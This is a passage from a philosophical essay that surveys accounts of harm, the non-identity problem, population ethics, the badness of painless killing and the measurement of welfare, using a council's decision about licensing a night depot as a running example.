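*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) defends the before-the-act baseline by distinguishing between being in a harmed state and harming someone. The dying patient suffers harm because their condition is getting worse, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harms them. This is a sensible description of the patient, but it is less useful for the welfare test, which is about the effects of acts.

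### When something worse was waiting

The counterfactual account has a problem with preemption, where one harm prevents a worse one. Suppose a punch breaks a man's nose, but without it he would have taken a worse blow from a baseball bat. The account implies that the punch benefits him.

In Norcross's version, both attacks come from the same person. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach famous for his temper, chokes a philosopher who has annoyed him. Without the anger-management classes he has been taking, he would have done something more violent, so the choking counts as a benefit. The more vicious an attacker is, the more easily his attacks will count as benefits, because he was likely to do something worse. By the same reasoning, a council could make the full licence harmless to the neighbours by being ready to approve something worse, such as a scrapyard in the same street.

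The counterfactual account also has the opposite problem of counting some kind acts as harms. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman imagines cheering up a sad friend with a few kind words. If he had kept quiet, he would have invited her to a restaurant, which would have cheered her up even more. The account therefore implies that his kind words harmed her.

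Carlson argues that the account's judgments about harm also fail to match what people have reason to do. A darts player can win $1,000 by hitting one board or $100 by hitting another. A thin ring around the $1,000 board pays $1,200, but the player isn't good enough to aim for it. If the player hits the $1,000 board but would have hit the ring by missing, the account counts hitting the board as a harm. A miss at the $100 board would have won nothing, so the account counts hitting that board as a benefit, even though the player has no reason to choose it over the $1,000 board.

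Comparing each act with the best option the player could have chosen gives sensible advice about the darts but a strange result for the depot. If the council applies this baseline to each person separately, the day-only licence counts as harming the workers even though they rise from 3 to 3.3, because either other option would have taken them to 3.4. Carlson also constructs a version of the problem with coin tosses, where nobody chooses anything, so there is no best choice to use as the baseline.

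Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, thinks preemption is not obviously fatal, and relies on the distinction between overall harm and harm in some respect. Choking someone is certainly bad for them in one respect, and this may be what people notice. But the total reading adds up overall gains and losses, so the choking would still count as a gain.

### The golf clubs that Robin never gets

In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman hadn't changed his mind, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

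Hanna accepts that Batman's change of mind harms Robin, though only slightly. The Joker seems to harm Robin, and he does so only by getting Batman to change his mind. If the Joker's meddling is harmful because it keeps Robin from getting the clubs, Batman's change of mind is harmful for the same reason. Hanna adds that the account doesn't turn every missed chance to be generous into a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. If he hadn't made that decision, he might never have considered the idea, and Robin still wouldn't have got the car.

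Anyone who finds this too strict could require a loss to reach some minimum size before it counts as a harm. But with a minimum of 0.2 points for a year, the full licence would harm nobody, even though 300 people would lose 30 point-years between them.

### A hundred buttons

"If the council hadn't granted the licence" could mean that the council did nothing, that it wasn't there, or that it did whatever it was next most likely to do. The Knight case is a strong reason to reject the third reading. In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross argues that the other two also fail.

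Norcross imagines a woman who stumbles on a twisted scientist's experiment. A victim will suffer excruciating agony unless she presses one of a hundred buttons. Button 99 would reduce the agony slightly, button 98 slightly more, and so on down to button 0, which would prevent it entirely. She presses 99. The victim would have suffered slightly more if she had done nothing or had never turned up, so she has benefited him on either comparison. But Norcross thinks she has clearly harmed him, because she could have pressed 0.

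Norcross also thinks that acts are better or worse than one another rather than simply right or wrong. He concludes that there is no basic fact about whether an act harms someone. An act leaves a person worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another, and which alternative people have in mind depends partly on the conversation. In Norcross's example, his father's will leaves him half the estate. He would have inherited everything without a will, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. People can truly say that the will harmed him if they are discussing his plans to invest the whole estate, or that it benefited him if they are discussing his conduct.

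Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account, which compares the outcome of an act with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. On this view the woman benefited the victim, although only a monster would have chosen 99. To test Norcross's reaction, Eggleston reverses the case. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and Angela presses a button that reduces it slightly, when she could have pressed one that removed it all. Reasoning like Norcross's would suggest that she benefits him. Eggleston thinks she harms him, since she takes away some of the pleasure he was about to have.

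In another variant, the scientist adds eleven buttons, ten of which would make the agony worse than if nobody pressed anything. If pressing 99 still counts as a harm, that seems even odder than before. If it now counts as a benefit, then adding buttons that nobody presses has turned a harm into a benefit. Eggleston also points out that if Norcross is right, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act a harm, and what I said was true, but the act wasn't a harm." English speakers know that "I" and "here" refer to different things in different conversations, but they don't seem to think "harm" works this way.

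The reversed case is fairly persuasive. The point about language is weaker, because people who disagree about a will or a pay offer often ask "worse off than what?" But a criterion of wrongness can't take its baseline from the conversation. If it did, neighbours talking about their quiet nights could correctly call the licence wrong, while councillors talking about the other site could correctly call the same licence permissible.

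### Repairs to the counterfactual account

Neil Feit keeps the usual baseline but lets several events harm someone together. On his account, a group of events harms a person if it is the smallest group such that the person would have been better off if none of them had happened. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* gives an example where this helps. Al Capone shoots a rival while stepping on a detonator that blows the rival up. Either the shot or the explosion would have killed the man, so neither made him worse off by itself, but together they did. A drawback of Feit's account is that the shot alone still isn't a harm. The account also helps less with the victim in Knight's case, because the worse attack never happens and so can't be part of the group.

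Immerman changes the baseline by holding that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. Knight's victim would have been fine if Knight had done nothing, so the choking harms him. The sad friend would have stayed sad, so the kind words don't harm her.

Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that Immerman's account gives the wrong result when someone does two things at once. Suppose Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, because he would have avoided the kick, so the account implies that the *song* harms him. If the kick is softer and the song nicer, the account implies that the kick is harmless, because Brian would have missed the song if Alexander had done nothing.

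The obvious repair, asking what would have happened if Alexander had neither sung nor done anything instead of singing, fails if he wants to show off his multitasking and has no interest in doing only one thing to Brian. He then wouldn't have kicked Brian without singing or doing something in its place, so the song still counts as a harm. Another repair compares a world where Alexander does only the act in question with one where he does nothing. Johansson and Risberg give a counterexample with two chemicals that cause enormous pain separately but enormous pleasure together. If someone injects another person with both, each injection counts as a harm under this test, even though the recipient feels wonderful.

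These cases are realistic, because councils often do several things at once. If the council granted the full licence and cut the neighbours' taxes on the same day, the licence would be harmless on Immerman's account as long as the tax cut made up for the noise.

Thieme thinks the standard counterfactual account goes wrong by treating every description of an act as equally relevant. Arya, who has a painful disease, must take one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. One blue drug, B, would leave her with a life not worth living, and the other, C, would be worse still. She takes B because she likes blue, and would otherwise have taken C, so on the counterfactual account B benefits her. Thieme counts an available outcome as worth wanting if it is more like the best one than the worst, mainly in lifetime welfare. An act harms someone if performing it settles that they get an outcome not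 worth wanting. Taking B means taking a blue drug, and both blue drugs lead to such outcomes, so B harms Arya. Likewise, a punch harms its victim if the attacker could have left him alone, even if the attacker would otherwise have shot him.

Thieme acknowledges that "close enough to the best" is vague, but its dependence on the range of options seems to me a worse problem.

Pressing button 99 counts as a harm on this account, because the result is much nearer to the worst outcome than to the best. But if the scientist added buttons for worse and worse agonies, up to number 250, the result of pressing 99 would be nearer to the best outcome, and pressing it would count as a benefit. Eggleston objects to this kind of instability in Norcross's view. The day-only licence again counts as harming the workers, since 3.3 is the worst result available to them.

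### Causing a bad state

Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin have instead defended accounts on which an act harms someone by causing them to be in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, whatever the alternative would have been. These accounts are appealing partly because they could explain how an act can harm people who would not otherwise exist. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, also argues that harms and benefits are asymmetrical, because preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more than providing equal or even larger benefits. If so, the council can't simply subtract the neighbours' lost sleep from the workers' gains.

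Accounts of harm that don't use a comparison miss some clear harms. In an example that Unruh adapts, a professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still very intelligent, so she isn't in a bad state, but she seems to have been harmed. Johansson and Risberg add that, on these accounts, painless killing would normally be harmless, since being dead isn't bad in itself in the way that pain is.

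A causal account can include a comparison by counting a state as bad if the person would have been better off without it. Northcott's *Harm and Causation* defends an account that combines causation with a contrast in this way. But the simplest version has the same problem as the counterfactual account, because it counts some generous acts as harms. Suppose Batman gives Robin very good golf clubs when he would otherwise have given him even better ones. He causes Robin to own merely very good clubs, and Robin would have been better off not being in that state. On this account, the gift therefore harms him.

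Unruh's hybrid account combines the two approaches. A person suffers harm if and only if they are badly off or their well-being is lower than it was before. The professor suffers harm because they have lost well-being, and someone born with a painful condition suffers harm because they are badly off, even though they have never been better off. Unruh argues that the two kinds of harm are related because in each case something adversely affects the person's actual welfare.

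Under the full licence, the 300 neighbours suffer harm on this account. So do the workers, if 3.4 is below the point at which life is neither good nor bad. But the account doesn't show whether the council harms any of them. In later work, Unruh discusses a pill that raises someone's well-being for a short time. The person suffers harm when their well-being falls, but the pill doesn't harm them, because it didn't cause the fall. A council that adopts the hybrid account therefore needs a theory of causation before it can judge whether its decision harms anyone.

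### When nothing settles what would have happened

An account of harm that compares an act with what would otherwise have happened works only if there is a fact about what would have happened. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, describe Ruth, who plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to turn. If she turns right, she will very probably find treasure, and if she turns left, a gang will very probably enslave her. She dies before she gets there. There is no fact about how the coin would have landed, so if the rest of her life would have been worth either 5 or −5, there is no fact about whether her death harmed her.

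Peet and Pitcovski think that defenders of the counterfactual account can accept this. They are more worried about some interpretations of quantum mechanics, on which the laws of nature give only probabilities and very strange events always have some tiny chance of happening. Suppose someone dies at 20. In three of the nearest possible worlds where they survive, the rest of their life is worth 2, 4 and 6. In a fourth, a freak quantum event damages their brain and leaves them in agony, and the rest of their life is worth −10. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, all four worlds are equally near, so the death is anything from a loss of 6 to a gain of 10. The same problem arises for almost every event that people call a harm.

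Ignoring the freak worlds causes trouble when the freak event is the one that actually happens. Suppose a drug normally leaves patients at a welfare level of 0, patients who refuse it stay at 5, and one patient takes it and by a fluke rises to 10. Taking the drug benefited her. But refusing it would have benefited her too, because if she had refused, it would have been true that taking it would have left her at 0. Peet and Pitcovski conclude that philosophers must reject the counterfactual account, accept extreme indeterminacy or give up some appealing principles about harm and benefit. Rejecting the account seems best to them, but they see no other account that can explain why death is bad for the person who dies.

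Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that they wouldn't have been. If a thief steals a bicycle, its owner might otherwise have had a pleasant ride or might have collided with a lorry.

This is a serious problem for anyone who needs a fact about each victim, but it matters less to a council deciding in advance, which can weight each outcome by its probability. If the three ordinary lives are equally likely and the freak one has a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected loss from dying at 20 is almost exactly 4.

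### Formal measures of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this kind of weighting into a formula, and a rival definition soon followed; both were written for automated decisions. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action, y* an outcome that the default might have produced, and U the affected person's utility, a number for how well things go for them. The harm is then:

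h(a, x, y) = ∫ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)} dy*

For each outcome that the default might have produced, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been and multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened. The "max" replaces negative amounts with zero, so cases where the default would have been worse don't cancel the harm. Averaging h over the possible outcomes of a gives the expected harm before acting. Swapping the two U terms gives the benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default.

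In the paper's medical example, half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, against 0.3 for Treatment 1, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer Treatment 1, and they account for this preference by giving harm extra weight, λ.

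With refusal as the default, the full licence for the depot brings 50 point-years of benefit and 30 of harm, summed across people. The council should prefer it to refusal only if 50 is greater than 30 × (1 + λ), that is, if λ is less than two-thirds.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm by Richens and colleagues' definition. Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead. On their definition, an act harms someone if the outcome's utility is below that level and choosing the act over some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one.

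Their test for causation lets us hold some facts fixed, which deals with many preemption cases. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball didn't kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack. So the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

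The default level also distinguishes Robin's golf clubs from a waiter's tip. American waiters can expect tips, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter, while Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, but it is a problem for the welfare test. If Robin's default is low because he isn't entitled to the clubs, then judgements about harm already depend on judgements about what people are owed, and harm can't be the basic explanation of why acts are wrong.

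A later paper, *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025), identifies a further difficulty with simply counting the people an act harms. Its example has three hypothetical ways of managing latent tuberculosis, with results scored from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Results | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 of patients score 1, 5/6 score 4 | 3.5 |
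| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 score 2, 1/2 score 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 score 3, 1/6 score 6 | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A hospital that started with no treatment and switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would end up using weak antibiotics, which harm most patients compared with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility, which is the same for all three options. The formula from Richens and colleagues also ranks them equally if harm has no extra weight. With any extra weight, it favors whichever option is the default, because every switch risks some harm and offers no average gain.

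*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the count of people harmed but adds a separate figure for the size of the losses. When one option does better than another on average, its "harm rate" is the share of people who do worse under it. For the full licence compared with refusal, the rate is 300 out of 850, or about 35%.

### Whether the test needs the idea of harm

In 2012 Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed that moral theorists stop using the notion. Johansson and Risberg think he gives up too soon. They propose that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely. A punch can adversely affect someone who would otherwise have been hit with a bat, just as a stock market crash can adversely affect an economy that would otherwise have suffered another crash. This account fits most of the cases, but they don't analyse what "adversely affect"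 means, and people who disagree about the depot would probably disagree about what it means too.

Feit takes a position in between: harm exists but plays a smaller part in moral theory than most philosophers suppose. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence of the counterfactual account fails.

The total reading of the welfare test could still work under Bradley's proposal. The council needs only each person's welfare under each option, and it can rank the options from those figures without judging who harms whom. It would still need to choose a baseline below which an option counts as wrong. Today's level of welfare is a poor baseline, because Norcross's doctor would then act wrongly on account of a decline that nobody could prevent. Refusal is also a poor baseline, because even the worst of the three options would then be permissible. The remaining baseline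 is the best available alternative, which makes the test as demanding as the maximising rule.

On the individual reading, an act is wrong because it makes a particular person worse off, so the reading needs the concept of harm or something very like it. Its defenders have to choose a baseline for each person. If they choose the best outcome that person could have had, every option in the depot case is wrong, because the full licence harms 300 neighbours, refusal harms 500 people near the other site, and the day-only licence harms 50 neighbours and all the workers.

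## Judging acts that decide who exists

Every baseline the council might use for the depot assumes that the same people exist whatever the council does. Acts that create or end lives don't fit this assumption. A newborn has no earlier level of welfare that anyone could have lowered, and someone who has died is no longer badly off. The change Δuᵢ is the difference between two levels of welfare, and in these cases one level seems to be missing.

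In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Creating Sam is clearly wrong, but it doesn't lower his welfare from a higher level. The easiest way to compare the two outcomes is to count never existing as 0, the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Parfit prefers to say that Sam's life is bad for him in itself, while never existing would not have been bad for him. David Heyd refuses to compare existence with non-existence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Heyd accepts that creating even someone like Sam isn't wrong, though he doesn't call it permissible either.

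### A worse life for a different child

Suppose Clare can conceive a child now whose whole life will be worth 40, or wait two months and conceive one whose life will be worth 70. The case is adapted from Parfit, who measures the two lives in years, 40 and 80. The later child would come from a different egg and sperm, so it would be a different person. If Clare conceives now, her child can't complain of missing out on 70, because waiting would have given that life to somebody else. Nobody else loses anything. On the individual reading, Clare does nothing wrong, yet most people think she ought to wait. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

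It is easy to miss because people can truly say that waiting would be better for "her child", but those words refer to one person if she conceives now and to another if she waits. By contrast, Ruth is already pregnant and refuses a painless treatment that would raise her child's life from 40 to 70, so her child loses 30.

Under the total reading, Clare's choice is wrong only if the baseline is waiting, which would have raised the total by 30 more than conceiving now. Compared with having no child, conceiving now raises the total by 40.

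The problem also arises for whole societies. Parfit imagines a community choosing a cheap energy policy whose floods and heat waves will kill many people centuries later. The policy also changes when people conceive, and by then nobody alive would have existed under the cleaner policy. If the victims' lives are worth living, the policy is worse for none of them. A real night depot would also affect who exists, though on a smaller scale, by changing when its workers were at home and therefore which children they had. Courts face the problem when a child with a serious genetic disorder sues doctors who failed to warn the parents before conception. Most courts reject the claim because the child would not otherwise have existed.

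The philosopher David Boonin accepts that choices like Clare's aren't wrong. He compares them to keeping a fairly small sum of money that could have saved a distant child's life, which most people think is worse than giving it away but not wrong. He admits that his view also has an implication that is harder to accept: it would not be wrong to choose a slightly cheaper energy policy whose toxic waste will kill tens of thousands of people in five hundred years, if those people would not otherwise have existed. Boonin suggests that people resist this because a low level of welfare is normally a sign that someone has been made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who clearly distinguish the two still think such choices are wrong.

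Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some other act would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights or have any other moral flaw. This seems right in Clare's case. People who give to charity give something up, but we can suppose that Clare would give up nothing by waiting two months.

### A circle of improvements

Bramble's distinction between narrow and wide welfarism matters in Clare's case, though it didn't in the depot case. On the narrow view, the two outcomes are equally good, because neither of Clare's possible children would exist in both, so neither counts. On the wide view, it doesn't matter who the child is, and waiting is better by 30.

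Bramble gives an example with three possible worlds that makes trouble for the narrow view.

| World | Adam | Bill | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | doesn't exist |
| B | doesn't exist | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | doesn't exist | 2 |

Only Bill exists in both A and B, and he is better off in B, so B is better than A. Only Cassie exists in both B and C, and she is better off in C, so C is better than B. Only Adam exists in both C and A, and he is better off in A, so A is better than C. Each step from A to B to C and back to A is therefore an improvement. A wide welfarist can say that the three worlds are equally good, since each contains one person at 2 and one at 1. A narrow welfarist has to deny that "better than" is transitive, that is, deny that C must be better than A if C is better than B and B is better than A.

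The circle is a smaller problem for a test of wrongness than for a theory of value. Parfit insists that how good an outcome is can't depend on which other outcomes someone could bring about, but he accepts that the rightness of an act can. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, mentions a rule that uses this. When every option is worse than some other option, we may choose whichever is worse by the smallest amount. Each of the three worlds is worse than another by 1, so the rule permits all three choices.

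Another of Parfit's examples is harder to escape. The numbers are years of life, and each extra year is an equal benefit.

| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | – | – | 120 |
| E | – | 60 | 25 | – | 85 |
| F | – | – | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Kate lives ten years longer in E than in D, and Ruth lives five years longer in F than in E. The narrow view therefore ranks E above D and F above E, which is clearly the wrong order. The problem remains when we consider all three options together, because Kate could have lived longer if we choose D, and Ruth could have if we choose E. Only F leaves nobody worse off than they could have been, so the individual reading requires us to choose F, the worst outcome of the three.

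### More people or better lives

The wide view is ambiguous when the number of people changes. "Better for whoever exists" could mean a higher total or a higher average, and the two can conflict. For example, 1,000 billion people with a welfare level of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a higher total but a lower average than 10 billion different people at level 80.

| Measure | 10 billion at 80 | 1,000 billion at 1 |
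|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 800 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Average welfare | 80 | 1 |
| Total, after subtracting 5 for each person | 750 billion | −4,000 billion |

If populations are ranked by total welfare, then for any large population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Someone who also holds that an act is wrong if it produces less total welfare than the best alternative must say that choosing the smaller, happier population over the larger one would be wrong.

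Judging by average welfare avoids this but has other strange results. One person at 81 would be better than 10 billion at 80. Having a very happy child would make things worse if everyone else were happier still. Creating people who suffer can even count as an improvement. If ten people are at −100, adding ten more at −90 raises the average to −95.

The last row of the table shows critical-level utilitarianism, which counts a life as an improvement only if it is above some positive level, here 5. This avoids the conclusion in this case, but each life at 1 now counts as a loss of 4, so creating a hundred people at 1 counts as −400, while creating one person at −50 counts as only −55. Under this theory, creating the tormented person is better than creating a hundred people whose lives are worth living, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion.

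Parfit proposed that an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. The larger population has 1.25 times as much welfare in total, but each person has only one-eightieth as much, so the second consideration could easily outweigh the first. The proposal can't settle closer cases, though, without a way to weigh the two. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit also defends a form of lexical superiority, the idea that some goods are worth more than any quantity of lesser ones.

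Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), however, argue in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement with 29 authors, that a theory can be acceptable without avoiding the conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that nobody can avoid it without giving up some other principle. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, note that it arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not only for welfarist theories. These points weaken the objection to the total reading, but the conclusion is still hard to believe.

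The individual reading does better when the original 10 billion people exist either way and their welfare would fall from 80 to 1 so that 990 billion others could live at 1. Each of the original people would lose 79, so the act is wrong on this reading. If the two populations have no members in common, the individual reading permits either choice.

### Whether Clare harms her child

Some philosophers try to solve the non-identity problem by arguing that Clare does harm her child. On Elizabeth Harman's account, causing a bad state such as disease is enough for harm, so Clare can harm her child even if the child is glad to be alive. Gardner, in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, agrees that such acts can be harmful but objects to accounts of harm that make no comparison. Suppose a surgeon gives a blind patient dim vision. The surgeon causes what seems to be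 a bad state but hasn't harmed anyone.

Gardner compares the child's life with one in which the same child exists without the bad state. If Clare's child has a disease, we should imagine that child cured by a medical breakthrough, not a different child Clare could have had by waiting. The child would be better off cured, so the disease is a harm, and Clare caused it by conceiving. People already seem to think this way about cystic fibrosis. They judge it harmful by imagining the patient able to sleep and breathe easily, and it doesn't matter to them that the patient would not exist if the parents had never conceived.

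An obvious objection is that Gardner's account condemns nearly all parents. Everyone would be better off in some respect if they could live to 200, so all parents harm their children by creating people who can't. Gardner accepts this but argues that the reason against causing a harm is weaker the more different the world would have to be for the harm to be absent. A world where people live to 200 is very different from ours, so the reason against ordinary procreation is extremely weak. By the same principle, Clare's choice is less objectionable than Ruth's, because curing Clare's child would take a medical breakthrough, while Ruth only has to accept treatment. Gardner thinks most people share this intuition.

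Parfit has a different objection. Sarah knows that any child she conceives will have the disease and die at forty, after a life well worth living. Most people think it isn't wrong for her to have a child. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so harm to the child can't by itself explain why only Clare acts wrongly. A defender of the harm-based approach could answer that both women have a reason not to conceive, but only Clare could become a parent without causing the harm.

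Pummer develops an answer of this sort by distinguishing reasons that can make an act required from reasons that can only make it permissible. The suffering in a possible life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while the happiness gives us a reason that can only make creating it permissible, and only to the extent that the life would contain more happiness than the alternative. Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. If the alternative is to create nobody, we may create her, because her happiness is enough to justify her suffering. If we could instead create Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering, creating Amy is wrong, because her life would contain no extra happiness to justify the six months of suffering.

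This avoids condemning everyone who has children, and it explains why creating miserable people is wrong while declining to create happy people is not. But, surprisingly, it also implies that if neither life would contain any suffering, we may create Amy, who would have 40 happy years, instead of Bobby, who would have 60. Pummer thinks people who object are probably failing to imagine a life with no boredom, frustration or pain. When both lives contain some suffering, Pummer adds, a life's happiness can weaken the reason its suffering gives us not to create it. On this approach, we can't judge Clare until we know why her possible children differ by 30 points, because 30 points of extra pain aren't equivalent to 30 points of missing pleasure.

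### Painless killing

Killing someone in their sleep causes no pain and leaves nobody in a bad state. On the counterfactual account, the death is still a harm because the person would otherwise have had more good life. When applied to death, this account is called the deprivation account. A hedonist can accept it, since a shorter life contains fewer pleasant experiences.

Gardner also judges a death by the life the person would have gone on to have, and quotes Thomas Nagel's point that the fact that death is inevitable doesn't show that living longer would not be good. The account implies that a death can benefit someone whose remaining life would have been bad overall.

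To measure the loss, the council would need to know where on its scale a life stops being worth living, which the licensing decision never required. Suppose a worker at 3 and a neighbour at 7 each have forty years left. If that point is 0, the worker would lose 120 point-years by dying and the neighbour 280. If it is 2, they would lose 40 and 200. The total reading makes killing the neighbour worse in both cases, merely because the neighbour is more satisfied with life.

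Replacement is a more serious problem for the total reading. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that would have had two more good years, worth 6 point-years, and raises another in its place that has two equally good years. The change in total welfare is −6 + 6 = 0, so on this reading the killing isn't wrong. In *Practical Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thought this argument might hold for animals with no sense of themselves as existing over time, but not for beings that want to go on living.

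Singer's distinction doesn't follow from adding up welfare. If someone kills a worker with 120 point-years left and creates a person who will enjoy 130, the total rises by 10. A desire theory alone doesn't change this, because the new person's satisfied desires could add up to more than the worker's frustrated ones. To count the killing as wrong, Singer has to deny that satisfying new desires makes up for frustrating existing ones, which changes how the test adds up gains and losses.

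John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, discuss a related argument, the Logic of the Larder, which holds that buying meat from happy animals does good because it causes more of them to exist. The argument applies to few real farms. About 99.9% of chickens raised for meat in the United States live in large industrial operations, where John and Sebo think their lives are clearly worse than never existing. They agree that farming happy animals could in theory be permissible or even required, but they recommend a policy of not eating animals because eating animals makes people care less about them. In one experiment they cite, participants who had just eaten beef rated a cow's claim to moral concern at 5.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.08 for those who had eaten nuts.

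That is a small difference after a single snack, and it is weak evidence about lasting attitudes. John and Sebo's case for the policy also rests on evidence that people who try to eat only humane meat often break their own rules. Even if the policy is right, it makes killing a happy hen wrong only because of how people will then treat other animals, so the killing would not be wrong if the farmer's attitudes never changed.

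The individual reading gives the more natural explanation, that the first hen loses 6 and the second hen's gain does nothing for her. But that explanation depends on not substituting one individual for another, which is also why Clare's act can't count as wrong on this reading.

### Which readings survive

The table below gives the verdicts under each reading, using the best available alternative as the baseline, counting never existing as 0 and ignoring side effects. Under the average reading, replacing the hen is wrong if we average over whole lives, because the same total welfare is then divided among more lives.

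| Act | Individual reading | Total reading | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating Sam, who will only suffer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless everyone else is even worse off |
| Clare conceiving at 40 instead of 70 | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Declining to have a happy child | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong if the child would be above average |
| Choosing 1,000 billion people at 1 over 10 billion others at 80 | Permissible | Required | Wrong |
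| Killing a happy hen and replacing her with an equally happy one | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |

One compromise is to use the total reading but give extra weight to gains and losses for individuals who exist either way. On this view, replacing the hen is wrong, and Clare's act is still wrong. But Parfit shows that the circular ranking returns. In moving from world A to world B, Bill gains 1, while replacing Adam, whose welfare is 2, with Cassie, whose welfare is 1, loses 1. Any extra weight on Bill's gain makes B better than A, and the same reasoning makes C better than B and A better than C.

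Another compromise is to forbid lowering the welfare of anyone who exists either way, and then, among the remaining options, to forbid any that makes things go much worse. This is close to Parfit's reply to Boonin, and it gives plausible verdicts about Clare and the hen. Unlike Parfit's principle, it forbids any loss to an existing person, so the council could not grant even the day-only licence.

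## Measuring human welfare and comparing it between people

The figures for Clare's possible children and for the depot are invented, but a real council has to get its figures from surveys, people's choices or health studies. Some critics doubt that welfare is a quantity that anyone could measure.

The physicist Sean Carroll (2011), in *The Moral Landscape*, criticises Sam Harris's book of the same name. Harris had compared unmeasured welfare to the number of breaths he took last Tuesday, which nobody knows although there is a correct answer. Carroll replies that he knows what a breath is but not what a "unit of well-being" is, so measuring welfare is a problem in principle and not only in practice. He adds that Harris ignores the real problem, which is how to balance different people's interests.

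Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, calls the difficulty of measuring welfare the "measurement problem". He replies that medicine is a science even though health has no clear metric either and what counts as healthy depends on the person. For example, being able to jump only 30 inches gives most people no reason to see a neurologist, but it does give a reason to a professional basketball player who used to jump 40 inches. Harris also doubts that his critic Carroll could name a unit of depression.

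This is a good answer to the claim that there are no facts without a unit. But applying the total reading of the welfare test means subtracting 30 point-years from 20, which requires amounts. Similarly, although doctors can treat a patient without a unit of health, health services have had to invent one to divide a budget between patients.

### Order, equal steps and comparability

Welfare scores can have three properties. They are ordered if a higher score means that the person is better off. They are evenly spaced if a rise from 3 to 4 is as large a gain as a rise from 7 to 8. They are comparable if a score, or a step between scores, means the same for different people. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* notes that researchers often assume people report their feelings in a way that makes the scores both evenly spaced and comparable.

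The individual reading only requires ranking each person's own levels of welfare, since it depends on whether each person ends up below their own baseline. The total reading also requires a scale with equal steps that are the same size for everyone. It doesn't require comparable levels, because if every neighbour reports a score one point too high, each still loses 0.1. Giving extra weight to the worst off does require comparable levels, because we have to know that the workers at 3 really are worse off than the neighbours at 7. Decisions about whom to create also require a zero point.

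### Asking people how satisfied they are

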